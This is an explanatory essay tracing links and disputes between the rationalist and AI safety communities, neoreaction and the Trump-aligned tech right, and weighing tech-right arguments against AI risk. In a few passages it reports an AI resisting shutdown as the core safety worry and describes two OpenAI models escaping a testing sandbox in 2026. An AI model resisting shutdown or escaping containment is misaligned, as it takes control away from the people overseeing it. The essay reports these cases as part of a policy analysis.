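# Why the American tech right opposes AI safety, and whether the two were ever one movement

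## What did the tech right and the AI safety movement share online?

AI safety is research and advocacy meant to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, including the loss of human control over it. The tech right is a loose set of American technology investors, founders and officials who backed Donald Trump in the 2024 election or serve in his administration. Many of them now treat AI safety as an enemy, but the two groups share some history. In the late 2000s, several of the people who worked out the arguments about AI risk debated the founder of neoreaction on blogs and once on stage. Neoreaction is an anti-democratic current that later influenced part of the tech right. The investor Peter Thiel backed people on both sides. Writers disagree about how much this history explains, and some hold that AI safety and the far right belong to a single movement.

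### Who belongs to which group

People in AI safety work at universities, AI companies and small nonprofits. Much of their worry is about existential risk, which means human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The core of the worry, as Ozy Brennan describes it in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, is that engineers can switch off and debug an ordinary program that malfunctions, but a very capable AI with the wrong goals would not want to be switched off. People mainly concerned about discrimination by algorithms or lost jobs usually place themselves in AI ethics instead, and many of them dislike AI safety.

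The rationalist community is the network around the blogs Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it, and its stated purpose is to help people form true beliefs and make good decisions. Many arguments about AI risk developed there, but the community overlaps only partly with the AI safety movement. Prominent figures such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to AI safety from academic careers, and many rationalists had other concerns. In LessWrong's 2014 reader survey, 16.2% of respondents chose "unfriendly AI" as the global catastrophe that worried them most, while 20.6% chose an engineered pandemic, according to *2014 Survey Results*.

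Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It is a large funder of AI safety work, but it also pays for malaria nets and animal welfare. Brennan points out that an effective altruist can accept the case for worrying about AI without accepting the more futuristic beliefs that often accompany it. Effective altruists and rationalists mix a great deal, but they are not the same group. In the 2014 LessWrong survey, 28.1% of respondents called themselves effective altruists and about half said they were not.

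Neoreaction is a far-right doctrine that rejects democracy. It began with Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who started the blog Unqualified Reservations in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. A November 2013 TechCrunch profile of the movement traced the label to the libertarian blogger Arnold Kling, who called Yarvin a "neo-reactionary" in 2010. Other important figures were the philosopher Nick Land, who coined the phrase "dark enlightenment", and the blogger Michael Anissimov. Some neoreactionaries hoped for a feudal or absolute monarchy, while Yarvin proposed to run the state as a corporation. TechCrunch judged pure neoreaction "an extreme minority position", even inside the technology industry.

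The tech right includes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Elon Musk, and David Sacks, the investor whom Trump picked as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Most of its members are not neoreactionaries, and they do not speak for everyone who works in technology. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and now writes its successor, Astral Codex Ten, remarked in *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?* that employees of tech companies lean ten to one towards the Democrats. The tech right is also distinct from the populist right, whose nationalist, religious and working-class-oriented conservatives often distrust large technology companies.

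### The shared forums

The oldest shared forums were mailing lists for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human lifespans and abilities. In the 1990s the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the programmer Hal Finney and a teenage Yudkowsky all wrote to one of them, the Extropians list. In November 2006, the blog notice *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* announced that the four of them and others had launched Overcoming Bias with the support of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

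Hanson and Yudkowsky became its main authors. Yudkowsky recalls in *Overcoming Bias* that he posted there every day from August 2007 to May 2009, and that the site drew about a quarter of a million page views a month. In March 2009 he founded LessWrong and moved his old posts there as its first content. Alexander joined soon afterwards as a regular contributor and left around 2013 to start his own blog, according to a short history of LessWrong on the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site.

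Yarvin commented on Overcoming Bias in its first years, and by October 2007, when his own blog was only months old, he was already quarrelling with Yudkowsky about how to think. In Unqualified Reservations' *Interstitial comments on Dawkins* (2007), he complained that Yudkowsky treated Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability as new evidence comes in, as the definition of all rational thought. Yarvin wrote that this might do for an AI, and allowed that Yudkowsky might even build the first one, but he argued that human beings also think by intuition and need it to make sense of history. His example was his own theory that modern progressive opinion descends from Christianity. He conceded that nobody could prove it as a proposition, and thought that readers shown the facts would either see the pattern or not.

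The same post is partly a sales pitch to Yudkowsky's readers. Yarvin argued that belief in God is so openly non-rational that people trying to overcome bias need hardly bother with it. He saw the real danger in received ideas that pass for rational, which for him were the progressive ones. This was a clever way to address readers who prided themselves on questioning what others take for granted, and it may help explain why some of them kept reading him.

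Yarvin, writing as Moldbug, disagreed with Hanson about government. Hanson had proposed futarchy, a system in which voters choose a country's goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to reach them, and Yarvin wrote a 7,400-word attack on the idea. In Overcoming Bias' *Reply to Moldbug*, Hanson called the attack confused and rambling, though he thought its author had enough "passion and potential" to deserve an answer. The two debated in public in January 2010. Moldbug (2010), in *The Hanson-Moldbug debate*, described it as his first public appearance since a school quiz show in the mid-1980s.

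Yarvin's main objection was that rich players could buy decisions. Suppose someone stands to gain X dollars from a government decision, and can push the market towards that decision by placing bets that will lose Y dollars on average. Rigging the market is profitable whenever X is greater than Y, so Yarvin demanded proof that Y would be greater than X in every market. By Yarvin's account, Hanson had offered a theoretical model, experiments with students and some real markets in which manipulators had failed, but none of it satisfied Yarvin. Hanson replied in *My Moldbug Debate* that one could start small, with markets on whether a company should fire its chief executive, and extend them only as they built up a good record. He also wrote that no data from the past century could test Yarvin's own belief in "single rulers running city-sized polities with iron fists and complete discretion",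 and ended by asking what more one could say to such a person.

The contact was real, and it was mostly argument. The two men shared an unusual interest in redesigning government from the ground up, but they disagreed about nearly everything that followed from it, including what would count as evidence.

Slate Star Codex gave neoreaction a second audience. Alexander first wrote a long summary of reactionary thought that put its case as strongly as he could, then worried that he had made it too persuasive. In October 2013 he published a much longer rebuttal, *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, which tested claims that modern society is in decline against figures on such things as suicide, crime and debt. Five months later he added a note saying that he no longer endorsed all of it and had unfairly treated Anissimov's views as all reactionaries' views, though he still thought many of the conclusions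 correct. The blog's readers could therefore find both a sympathetic account of neoreaction and one of the most detailed attacks on it.

### How large the overlap was

Of the 1,503 respondents to the 2014 LessWrong survey, 29 (1.9%) described their politics as neoreactionary. More respondents, 41, favored Hanson's futarchy, an idea with hardly any following elsewhere. On a shorter question about political leanings, 38.9% called themselves social democrats, 27.7% liberals, 25.2% libertarians and 4.5% conservatives.

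The 1.9% figure is rough, because respondents chose whether to take part and many skipped the detailed question about politics or gave answers that the organisers did not count separately. Neoreactionaries make up 3.6% of the 805 answers in the published tally, but they were a small minority by either measure.

LessWrong's neoreactionaries may still have been a noticeable part of neoreaction itself. Scott Alexander later described the movement on Astral Codex Ten as "a few hundred very online people LARPing about monarchy" (play-acting). If his estimate is roughly right, the 29 in one LessWrong survey were a sizeable share of the movement, and others surely read the site without taking the survey. LessWrong could therefore have mattered a lot to neoreaction even if few of its readers were neoreactionaries. The user who started the discussion *Neo-reactionaries, why are you neo-reactionary?*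 had discovered the movement through LessWrong and, though not a convert, wanted to hear from people who were.

Counting labels also misses people who held a neoreactionary opinion without using the name. The organisers asked respondents to rate their agreement with "human biodiversity" from 1 to 5. TechCrunch described the term as the neoreactionaries' phrase for what used to be called scientific racism, in particular the belief that groups differ in intelligence for genetic reasons. The average rating was 2.93, close to the midpoint, and roughly a quarter or more of the 1,321 people who answered gave it a 4 or a 5. It is hard to know what each of them took the phrase to mean, but respondents who rated it highly also tended to rate feminism and immigration lower. These ratings are better evidence of a shared idea than the 29 self-declared neoreactionaries are, and they count against any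 claim that the two groups shared only a website.

### Forums, patrons and ideas

People who say AI safety and the far right share an origin can mean three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The rationalists and Yarvin used the same forums, and this is well documented. They read one another and could have influenced one another, but from a distance it is hard to tell whether people on a forum are allies or opponents. The overlap is also little evidence about the tech right, which did not exist as a political group in 2010. Linking LessWrong to the investors around Trump requires separate evidence that neoreaction shaped what those investors think.

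People who link the two groups may mean that both had the same patrons, and the patron they name is nearly always Peter Thiel. TechCrunch listed the connections as they stood in 2013. Thiel had backed Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Anissimov had been media director. The co-founder of Tlon, Yarvin's software company, was among the first winners of a Thiel Fellowship, Thiel's grant programme for young entrepreneurs. Thiel had also co-founded the Seasteading Institute, which promotes floating cities, with Patri Friedman, who recommended Yarvin's blog in print. The institute put Yarvin on the programme of its 2009 conference, but he did not appear. The TechCrunch reporter added that these connections were not evidence of a conspiracy, and did not necessarily consider Thiel a neoreactionary. Such funding is good evidence of the donor's interests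 but much weaker evidence about the recipients, who may never have heard of each other. Anissimov is unusual in having belonged to both groups.

Or they can mean that both hold the same ideas. This sense is the hardest to pin down because people can share a premise and draw opposite conclusions from it. Brennan, who writes from inside the rationalist community and was answering its critics, uses Yudkowsky and Andreessen as an example. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody yet knows how to build a superhuman AI that would not wipe out humanity, and wants research stopped. Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that delay will cost lives. But both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread to other stars. Brennan compares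 them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree on almost everything about how to run a country.

The comparison does show a common worldview, one that outsiders notice faster than insiders do. But the premises on Brennan's list concern minds and technology, not democracy, race or who should rule, which are the subjects on which neoreactionaries disagree with most other people. Even a political idea can be adopted without the beliefs that originally came with it. In 2013 the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan gave a talk about "exit", the freedom to leave a badly run society and build another. Some listeners thought he sounded like Yarvin, who wanted small states to compete for residents who were free to leave. Srinivasan replied that he was a registered Democrat and was talking about emigration.

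## How did the two sides break between 2022 and 2024?

As late as 2022, AI safety was not associated with any political party. Andreessen had backed most Democratic presidential candidates since 1996, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, and Musk had voted for Joe Biden in 2020. Over the next two years, AI safety lost much of its public standing, gained organised opponents and became associated with the Democrats. The events behind these changes mostly had separate causes, and several had little to do with AI.

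### From FTX to the pause letter

Effective altruism was hurt first, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and it emerged that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken billions of dollars from customers. Bankman-Fried was probably the world's best-known effective altruist. He said he had set out to get rich to give the money away, and FTX's charitable fund had promised more than $100 million in grants that year, some of it for AI safety.

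Molly White, a critic of the crypto industry, observes in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that many people outside Silicon Valley first heard of effective altruism through Sam Bankman-Fried's rise and fall. She argued that the fraud suited the philosophy, because people who believe they should earn as much as they can in order to donate it can excuse almost any way of earning it. Leading effective altruists condemned Bankman-Fried at once and said that their ethics forbade fraud, but people still associated the movement with him. White also opposes the tech right, so the damage to effective altruism's reputation was not confined to one side of politics.

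The collapse of FTX also led regulators to crack down on crypto. Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, points out that the crypto investors who later complained of persecution rarely mentioned what had prompted the crackdown, including the FTX fraud and the run on Silicon Valley Bank that venture capital firms helped start. The FTX scandal both hurt a movement that funded much AI safety work and led to the crackdown that turned crypto donors against Biden.

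OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month FTX failed, and AI became a political subject within weeks. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. Musk and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In *Time* magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt and said governments should be ready to enforce it by bombing data centers. No company paused, but investors in AI now saw that some people wanted the state to stop the work altogether. Andreessen published his first long essay against AI regulation that June.

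By then the White House had begun talking to the industry. On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet to discuss the risks of AI, according to Akin Gump's *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* (2023). It made sense to start with the companies that had the most powerful models, but investors in smaller companies would later accuse the White House of writing the rules with the firms that already led the field.

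### Biden's order and the OpenAI board

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. He used Korean War-era national security powers to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a level that no existing model was known to have reached. Most of the order dealt with other matters, such as technical standards and the government's own use of AI, according to a July 2024 report in Fortune. George Packer writes in The Atlantic's *The Venture-Capital Populist* (2026) that one company found the reporting took one employee one day a year.

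Two days after the signing, Harris told an audience in London that AI could already be "existential" for a pensioner who lost health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. She wanted governments to deal with present harms as well as future catastrophes. People in AI safety and AI ethics had long competed for attention, and the administration now offered both groups something in a single programme. Combining the two made good sense for a Democratic coalition, but it also let Republicans attack safety testing and anti-discrimination policy together.

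Trump opposed Biden's executive order on AI almost immediately. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he promised to cancel it on his first day back in office and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", as The Washington Times (2024) reported. His complaint was about speech, and it came seven months before the best-known venture capitalists endorsed him, so they did not give him the idea of repealing the order.

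On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with its members. Two of the directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) describes Andreessen's fury that weekend at the "doomers", a hostile name for people who think AI may cause human extinction. White credits the episode with bringing wider notice to effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. She objects to commentators who then reduced the whole debate about AI to a contest between e/acc and effective altruism.

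There is little evidence that OpenAI's board fired Altman over safety. A law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety. But by then many people in Silicon Valley had decided that safety was the reason. As they saw it, a handful of people with safety sympathies had nearly destroyed the most valuable startup in the industry, and investors could easily imagine the same thing happening to one of their own companies.

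Even so, investors had not yet divided by party. In January 2024, on the Conversations with Tyler episode *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), Andreessen was still willing to discuss the best as well as the worst parts of Biden's order. That March he argued publicly with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, over open models, which anyone can download and alter. Khosla thought it reckless to give such technology away and asked whether Andreessen would have done so with the Manhattan Project (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). J.D. Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio, sided with Andreessen and said on X that left-wing bias was one of the biggest risks of AI and that open models were the remedy.

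### The fight over SB 1047

The first big legislative battle over AI safety took place in California. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care that it did not cause mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, co-sponsored the bill.

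Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Andreessen runs with Ben Horowitz, campaigned hard against the bill. The firm argued that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be held responsible for what other people did with them. Wiener replied that the cost threshold spared startups, and in August he dropped criminal penalties and a proposed new state agency, but these changes did not satisfy the bill's opponents.

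Opinion on the bill did not divide along party lines. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Musk backed it in August, six weeks after endorsing Trump. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, judged that the amended bill would probably do more good than harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them for something risky.

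Democrats did a lot to defeat the bill the investors feared most, which makes it harder to argue that AI policy drove those investors out of the Democratic Party. But the fight over it did change how the two sides saw each other. AI safety groups had tried to pass a binding law, venture capitalists had spent months organising to stop them, and each side then treated the other as a rival lobby.

### "Little tech" and Trump

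By the time Newsom vetoed the bill, Andreessen and Horowitz had already chosen their candidate. They had first set out their principles on 5 July 2024 in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), which argued that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to startups, or "little tech". They mainly objected to regulatory capture, in which a company uses regulation to protect itself from competitors. They argued that big companies can afford lawyers and lobbyists, so they help write rules that no small rival can meet. They promised to support any politician of either party who sided with startups.

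They had six complaints, most of them about regulators. They said regulators were using investigations and threats to cripple blockchain companies, and were preparing to do the same to AI. They also accused regulators of pressuring banks to drop founders the regulators disliked, and of stopping large companies from buying small ones. Their other complaints were that the government preferred big contractors when it bought technology, and that the Biden administration wanted to tax unrealized capital gains. Only one of the six was about AI, and it was a prediction that regulators would treat AI as they had treated crypto.

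On 16 July they endorsed Trump on their podcast. Andreessen called the tax plan "the final straw". The Treasury had proposed a 25% minimum tax for people worth more than $100 million, which would have counted gains on assets they had not yet sold. Andreessen reasoned that a founder whose company rose in value on paper would owe cash and would have to keep selling shares to pay it. He concluded that nobody would start companies and venture capital would be finished. He was describing the worst case, since the Treasury's plan let people whose wealth was mostly illiquid put off much of the tax in return for a charge. The plan also had little prospect of passing Congress.

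Andreessen turned next to AI. He said Biden's order would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of the few companies large enough to meet its terms, and wondered whether officials intended this. Critics thought the whole agenda self-serving. A writer for Tech Policy Press asked why venture capitalists had begun to worry about decades of weak productivity growth only when their own portfolios were at risk. Andreessen's firm had invested in AI startups, including Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral, and Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, which is not a "little tech" company. The argument about regulatory capture could still be right, but these interests are a reason to check the supporting stories carefully.

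### What did Biden's officials say?

One of those stories was about private meetings at the White House. On the podcast, Horowitz said he and Andreessen had met officials including Jeff Zients, the president's chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes the passage at length. Andreessen dates the decisive meeting to May 2024 and says that he and Horowitz decided in the parking lot afterwards to support Trump.

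Marc Andreessen has told the story of the White House meeting several times, and it has changed. In July 2024 he said that he and Horowitz had warned officials that regulating AI as a technology, rather than regulating its uses, would end in a ban on kinds of mathematics. In what he presented as a verbatim quotation, an official supposedly replied that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear age and could do the same to "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". In November he told the podcaster Joe Rogan about what the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* called a plan to control AI through regulatory capture. A few weeks later he said that officials had told him flatly not to fund AI startups. In January 2025 he gave *The New York Times* a milder version of the physics remark, which Mind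 Matters reprinted, in which the official said only that the government would classify mathematics or AI if it needed to.

Former Biden officials told Packer that nobody had announced any such plan. They remembered those present predicting that AI would cost so much to build that only a few companies could compete, and they pointed to several things the administration had done to help AI startups. "He needed a conversion story," one of them said. Altman, who attended other White House meetings with AI companies, also rejected Andreessen's account. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* quotes him as saying, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing." His denial is weak evidence because OpenAI would have been one of the favored companies, though he also called the administration ineffective and had no evident wish to protect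 it. Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)* reports that Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, avoided a direct yes or no when the journalist Ezra Klein asked him about the claim.

In July 2024, Horowitz complained that people in the White House thought they knew "that only a few companies will be able to field big models". His wording supports the officials on one point, since it describes a forecast, which they could have made without wanting it to come true. Most likely, officials made this forecast, perhaps with a careless comparison to nuclear secrecy, and two investors who already distrusted them over crypto heard a threat. No policy that Biden adopted would have limited AI to two or three companies.

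### The platform, Vance and Trump's own fears

Republicans adopted their platform on 8 July 2024, three days after *The Little Tech Agenda* appeared. The platform promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order" on the grounds that it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI (Republican Party, 2024). Directly above that is a longer and more specific promise to end the "unAmerican Crypto crackdown", which includes a right to mine Bitcoin. The platform doesn't mention existential risk. In *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer, who writes on technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the pledge on AI an "unsurprising backlash" against a president who had tried to make AI law by decree, a view a conservative could hold without knowing that the AI safety movement existed.

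Vance's argument was closer to the investors'. He had worked for Thiel as a venture capitalist before entering the Senate. At a hearing in July 2024, he accepted that some uses of AI were harmful but worried that people were using the danger to justify rules that would "frankly entrench the tech incumbents that we already have". Trump chose him as running mate the same month.

Trump sounded more frightened of AI than either of them. TIME's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War* (2024) reported that in June 2024 he told the YouTuber Logan Paul that AI was a "superpower" and "alarming". He described a fake video in which a president announces a missile launch and a rival fires back before anyone can check it. He also mentioned "those people that say it takes over the human race", without making clear whether he believed them. The Center for AI Policy's *Memo*, published before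 that month's presidential debate, quoted an earlier remark in which he called AI "so scary" and said something had to be done fast.

In the same interview with Paul, Trump insisted that the United States had to take the lead over China. Horowitz remembered him saying over dinner that "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win". Trump saw the danger as a reason to build faster, so his fears helped AI safety advocates less than they might have hoped. In his 92-minute speech accepting the Republican nomination in July, he mentioned AI once, to say how much electricity it would need.

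### What moved the investors?

The donations point mainly to crypto and to Musk. On 6 June 2024 Sacks held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco house that raised $12 million, much of it from crypto executives. Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, and Musk spent more than $250 million on the election. Andreessen Horowitz also put tens of millions of dollars into Fairshake, a crypto industry fund that helped candidates of both parties. Horowitz told employees in October that he would give money to support Harris, an old friend.

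Musk and Sacks were driven by grievances other than AI policy. Musk had signed the pause letter and went on to support SB 1047. Fortune reported in February 2024 that his quarrel with Biden was over electric cars. He thought the president favored carmakers with unionized workers, and he resented the White House for leaving Tesla out of an event in 2021. Packer traces Sacks's return to Trump to a grievance about censorship that began nearly two years before ChatGPT. Sacks had called Trump "disqualified" from office after the Capitol riot of January 2021, but he dropped the subject once Facebook and Twitter banned Trump, and from then on he talked about censorship.

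Packer gives a broader list of causes in Spokane Public Radio's *How Silicon Valley's new tech right has profited by aligning with MAGA* (2026): antitrust enforcement, money-laundering cases against crypto firms, the safety-testing rules and pressure from young progressive employees. He thinks all of them offended men who were used to running their industry without interference. Antitrust can explain their anger at Biden, but it is the weakest of these as a reason to prefer Trump. Trump's first administration had brought the original cases against Google and Facebook, and Vance had praised Lina Khan, the antitrust official many investors most disliked.

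Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, thinks policy was mostly a pretext and that the two venture capitalists wanted access. They complained on their podcast that Biden would not see them, and that Gary Gensler, who led the crackdown on crypto as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had ignored at least half a dozen requests. Trump had a three-hour dinner with them. Masnick is right that they dwell on access, but it is hard to separate from policy, because an investor who cannot meet a regulator has little chance of changing the regulator's mind.

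AI policy was a real grievance for Andreessen and Horowitz, but they objected mostly to rules that did not yet exist. The crypto cases were already costing their companies money, and they ranked the tax first among their complaints. AI policy hardly mattered to other leading figures. The new alliance would probably have formed even if Biden had never signed an order on AI. Its members were also a political minority where they lived. Santa Clara County, at the heart of Silicon Valley, gave Biden more than 72% of its vote in 2020, as The New York Review of Books noted in a piece on the supposed realignment.

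After the election that minority had a great deal of influence. Andreessen spent about half his time in the following weeks at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate. In December 2024 Trump named Sacks his special adviser for AI and crypto. Sacks took the job part-time, for no more than 130 days a year, and remained a partner in his own investment firm. Sriram Krishnan became senior policy adviser on AI. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, records that Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and had run its London office, which invested in crypto.

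## Why do tech-right investors and officials call AI safety a bid for control?

The investors and officials who gained influence under Trump argue that AI safety would give control of the technology to a few large companies or to the government. They also have other objections, most of which don't depend on neoreactionary beliefs. Some of them deny that AI will escape human control or kill people on a vast scale. Others accept that it might, but fear the safety measures more.

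Whether critics deny the risk of AI or fear the remedy affects how they respond to evidence. News of a dangerous AI system ought to trouble someone who has denied the risk. Someone who fears the remedy may find the same news alarming because frightened voters tend to let governments take more power. Many critics make both arguments, and Andreessen made both in a single essay.

### A tool without goals

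Andreessen published that essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, in June 2023 on the website of his firm, a16z. He argued that animals have drives because billions of years of evolution made them compete to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people write, own and control. In his view, it therefore cannot want anything and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He concluded that anyone who expects AI to decide to kill humanity is making a "category error". He also called the fear unscientific, arguing that the people who held it had not said what would prove them wrong or how anyone would know that danger was near.

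He also argued that developing AI is a moral obligation, because intelligent people do better in almost every part of life and AI can add to everyone's intelligence. That October he went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved was "a form of murder" (quoted by 404 Media). His firm still promotes the manifesto. Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) reposted their podcast episode about it on New Year's Day.

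The argument goes wrong in concluding that AI has no goals because it is not alive. When AI safety researchers say a system has a goal, they mean that it keeps choosing actions that lead to a certain result, and finds another route when something blocks the first. A chess program does this without any desire to win, and it beats nearly everyone who plays it. Researchers worry that a program with much broader abilities and a badly specified task would work around a person trying to switch it off, as it would any other obstacle, whether or not it had feelings.

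Andreessen asked for a testable claim. AI safety researchers have long made one, that capable models will sometimes escape the environments where their developers confine them. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 two OpenAI models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computer system for testing. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The escape is direct evidence against Andreessen's premise that people control whatever software they build and own, though it does not show that a model could kill everyone or would try to.

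In August 2025, when he was still Trump's AI adviser, Sacks denied the risk on different grounds (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). He wrote that people who feared AI had expected one model to improve itself suddenly and leave the others behind, but that the best models performed about equally well and five American companies kept overtaking one another. He also wrote that the models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives and needed people to prompt them and check their work.

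This argument is better than the toaster argument because anyone can check the facts behind it. The close competition did count against one popular story, in which a single system takes over the world before anyone can react. But it is weaker evidence about control, because five companies can each build something they do not know how to control, and close rivals have less time for testing. A model can also do harm without choosing its own objective, by pursuing one that a person gave it.

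Horowitz wanted government to regulate problems once they appeared. Techdirt quotes him comparing AI rules to banning the first cars because someone might one day build a car that goes 500 miles an hour and that nobody can steer. He added that nobody had built anything "on the way to sentience", but sentience is beside the point, as in the chess program example. The comparison with a ban fits Yudkowsky's proposal for a worldwide halt quite well, but not SB 1047, which would have regulated AI development without banning it. Waiting for harm is sensible for most technology, because the first accident is small enough to learn from. People in AI safety doubt that the first serious accident with a very capable AI would be small.

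Andreessen can call delaying AI murder only if he thinks a delay would have practically no effect on the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that AI could prevent all of those deaths, and that a law delayed this by one year. The 60 million people who died because of the delay would be 0.75% of the 8 billion alive today. If the same delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, it would save more lives than were lost, even leaving out future generations. If AI could prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of more than 0.075 points would be enough. Whether a delay would make anyone safer is a separate question, and plenty of people doubt it.

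Critics of Andreessen's manifesto mostly complained that he was attacking people who did not exist. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and raised the lives that AI might end. This criticism is a little unfair, because the pause letter concerned general-purpose models, which doctors and scientists also use.

Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote a friendlier reply, *My techno-optimism* (2023). He shared Andreessen's hope for a far better future but thought that the direction of technology mattered as well as its speed. He argued that some inventions protect people against the dangers of others, and that companies seeking profit will not develop enough of these protective inventions without a deliberate effort. The people he thanked for comments and help included Sriram Krishnan, later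 Trump's adviser on AI, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so people from the two sides could still help with the same draft in late 2023.

Some on the tech right continued to deny the risk after the sandbox escape. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to the military, called AI doomerism Silicon Valley's science-fiction fantasy, according to the title of a September 2026 report (Bolt, 2026).

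### Who pays for the alarm?

People who deny the risk have to explain why so many others believe in it. Andreessen offered three explanations in 2023. He thought AI developers who warned about their own work were boasting of its importance, and that professional AI safety researchers were "paid to be doomers". He also called concern about AI risk an apocalypse cult, of a kind he considered typical of California.

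Sacks used the second explanation to account for public opinion. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by billionaires in effective altruism. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organizations that warn about AI. She traced much of their money to four donors: the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. By her count, they had given more than $1 billion. She concluded that the movement was not grassroots and that its donors ran it from the top down.

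The $1 billion Weiss-Blatt counted is real and a large sum for such a young field, but it includes money for studying the risk as well as for influencing policy. By far the largest donor was Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and in early 2025 it offered about $40 million in grants for technical research on AI safety. The foundation is unlikely to have funded a laboratory that was building AI if it only wanted to frighten people about the technology. Sacks also named Bankman-Fried as a backer, but Bankman-Fried had given nothing since FTX collapsed three years earlier.

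Industry spends heavily too. Meta reported about $24 million of federal lobbying in 2024, and OpenAI reported nearly $1.8 million. Companies must disclose the subjects they lobby on, but not how much they spend on each, so nobody outside Meta knows how much of its total went to lobbying on AI. Over the past decade, donors linked to effective altruism have probably spent more on AI risk, including research, than technology companies have spent on lobbying about AI. Neither side's figure includes election spending.

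Spending is also a poor measure of influence, because grants to think tanks don't buy the kind of access to Trump that some technology billionaires have. In May 2026, a few of them talked him out of an executive order on AI, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*.

Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had changed minds. In it, 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. His figures match an international Ipsos survey that Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2025. That survey also found that 40% of Canadians and 36% of Dutch people thought the benefits were greater, and a network of American donors is unlikely to have caused the Dutch result. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a blog on effective altruism, gave Roytburg another reason to doubt the theory.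 He said that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the billionaires in question talk about extinction. If the donors had shaped public opinion, the public would presumably talk about extinction too.

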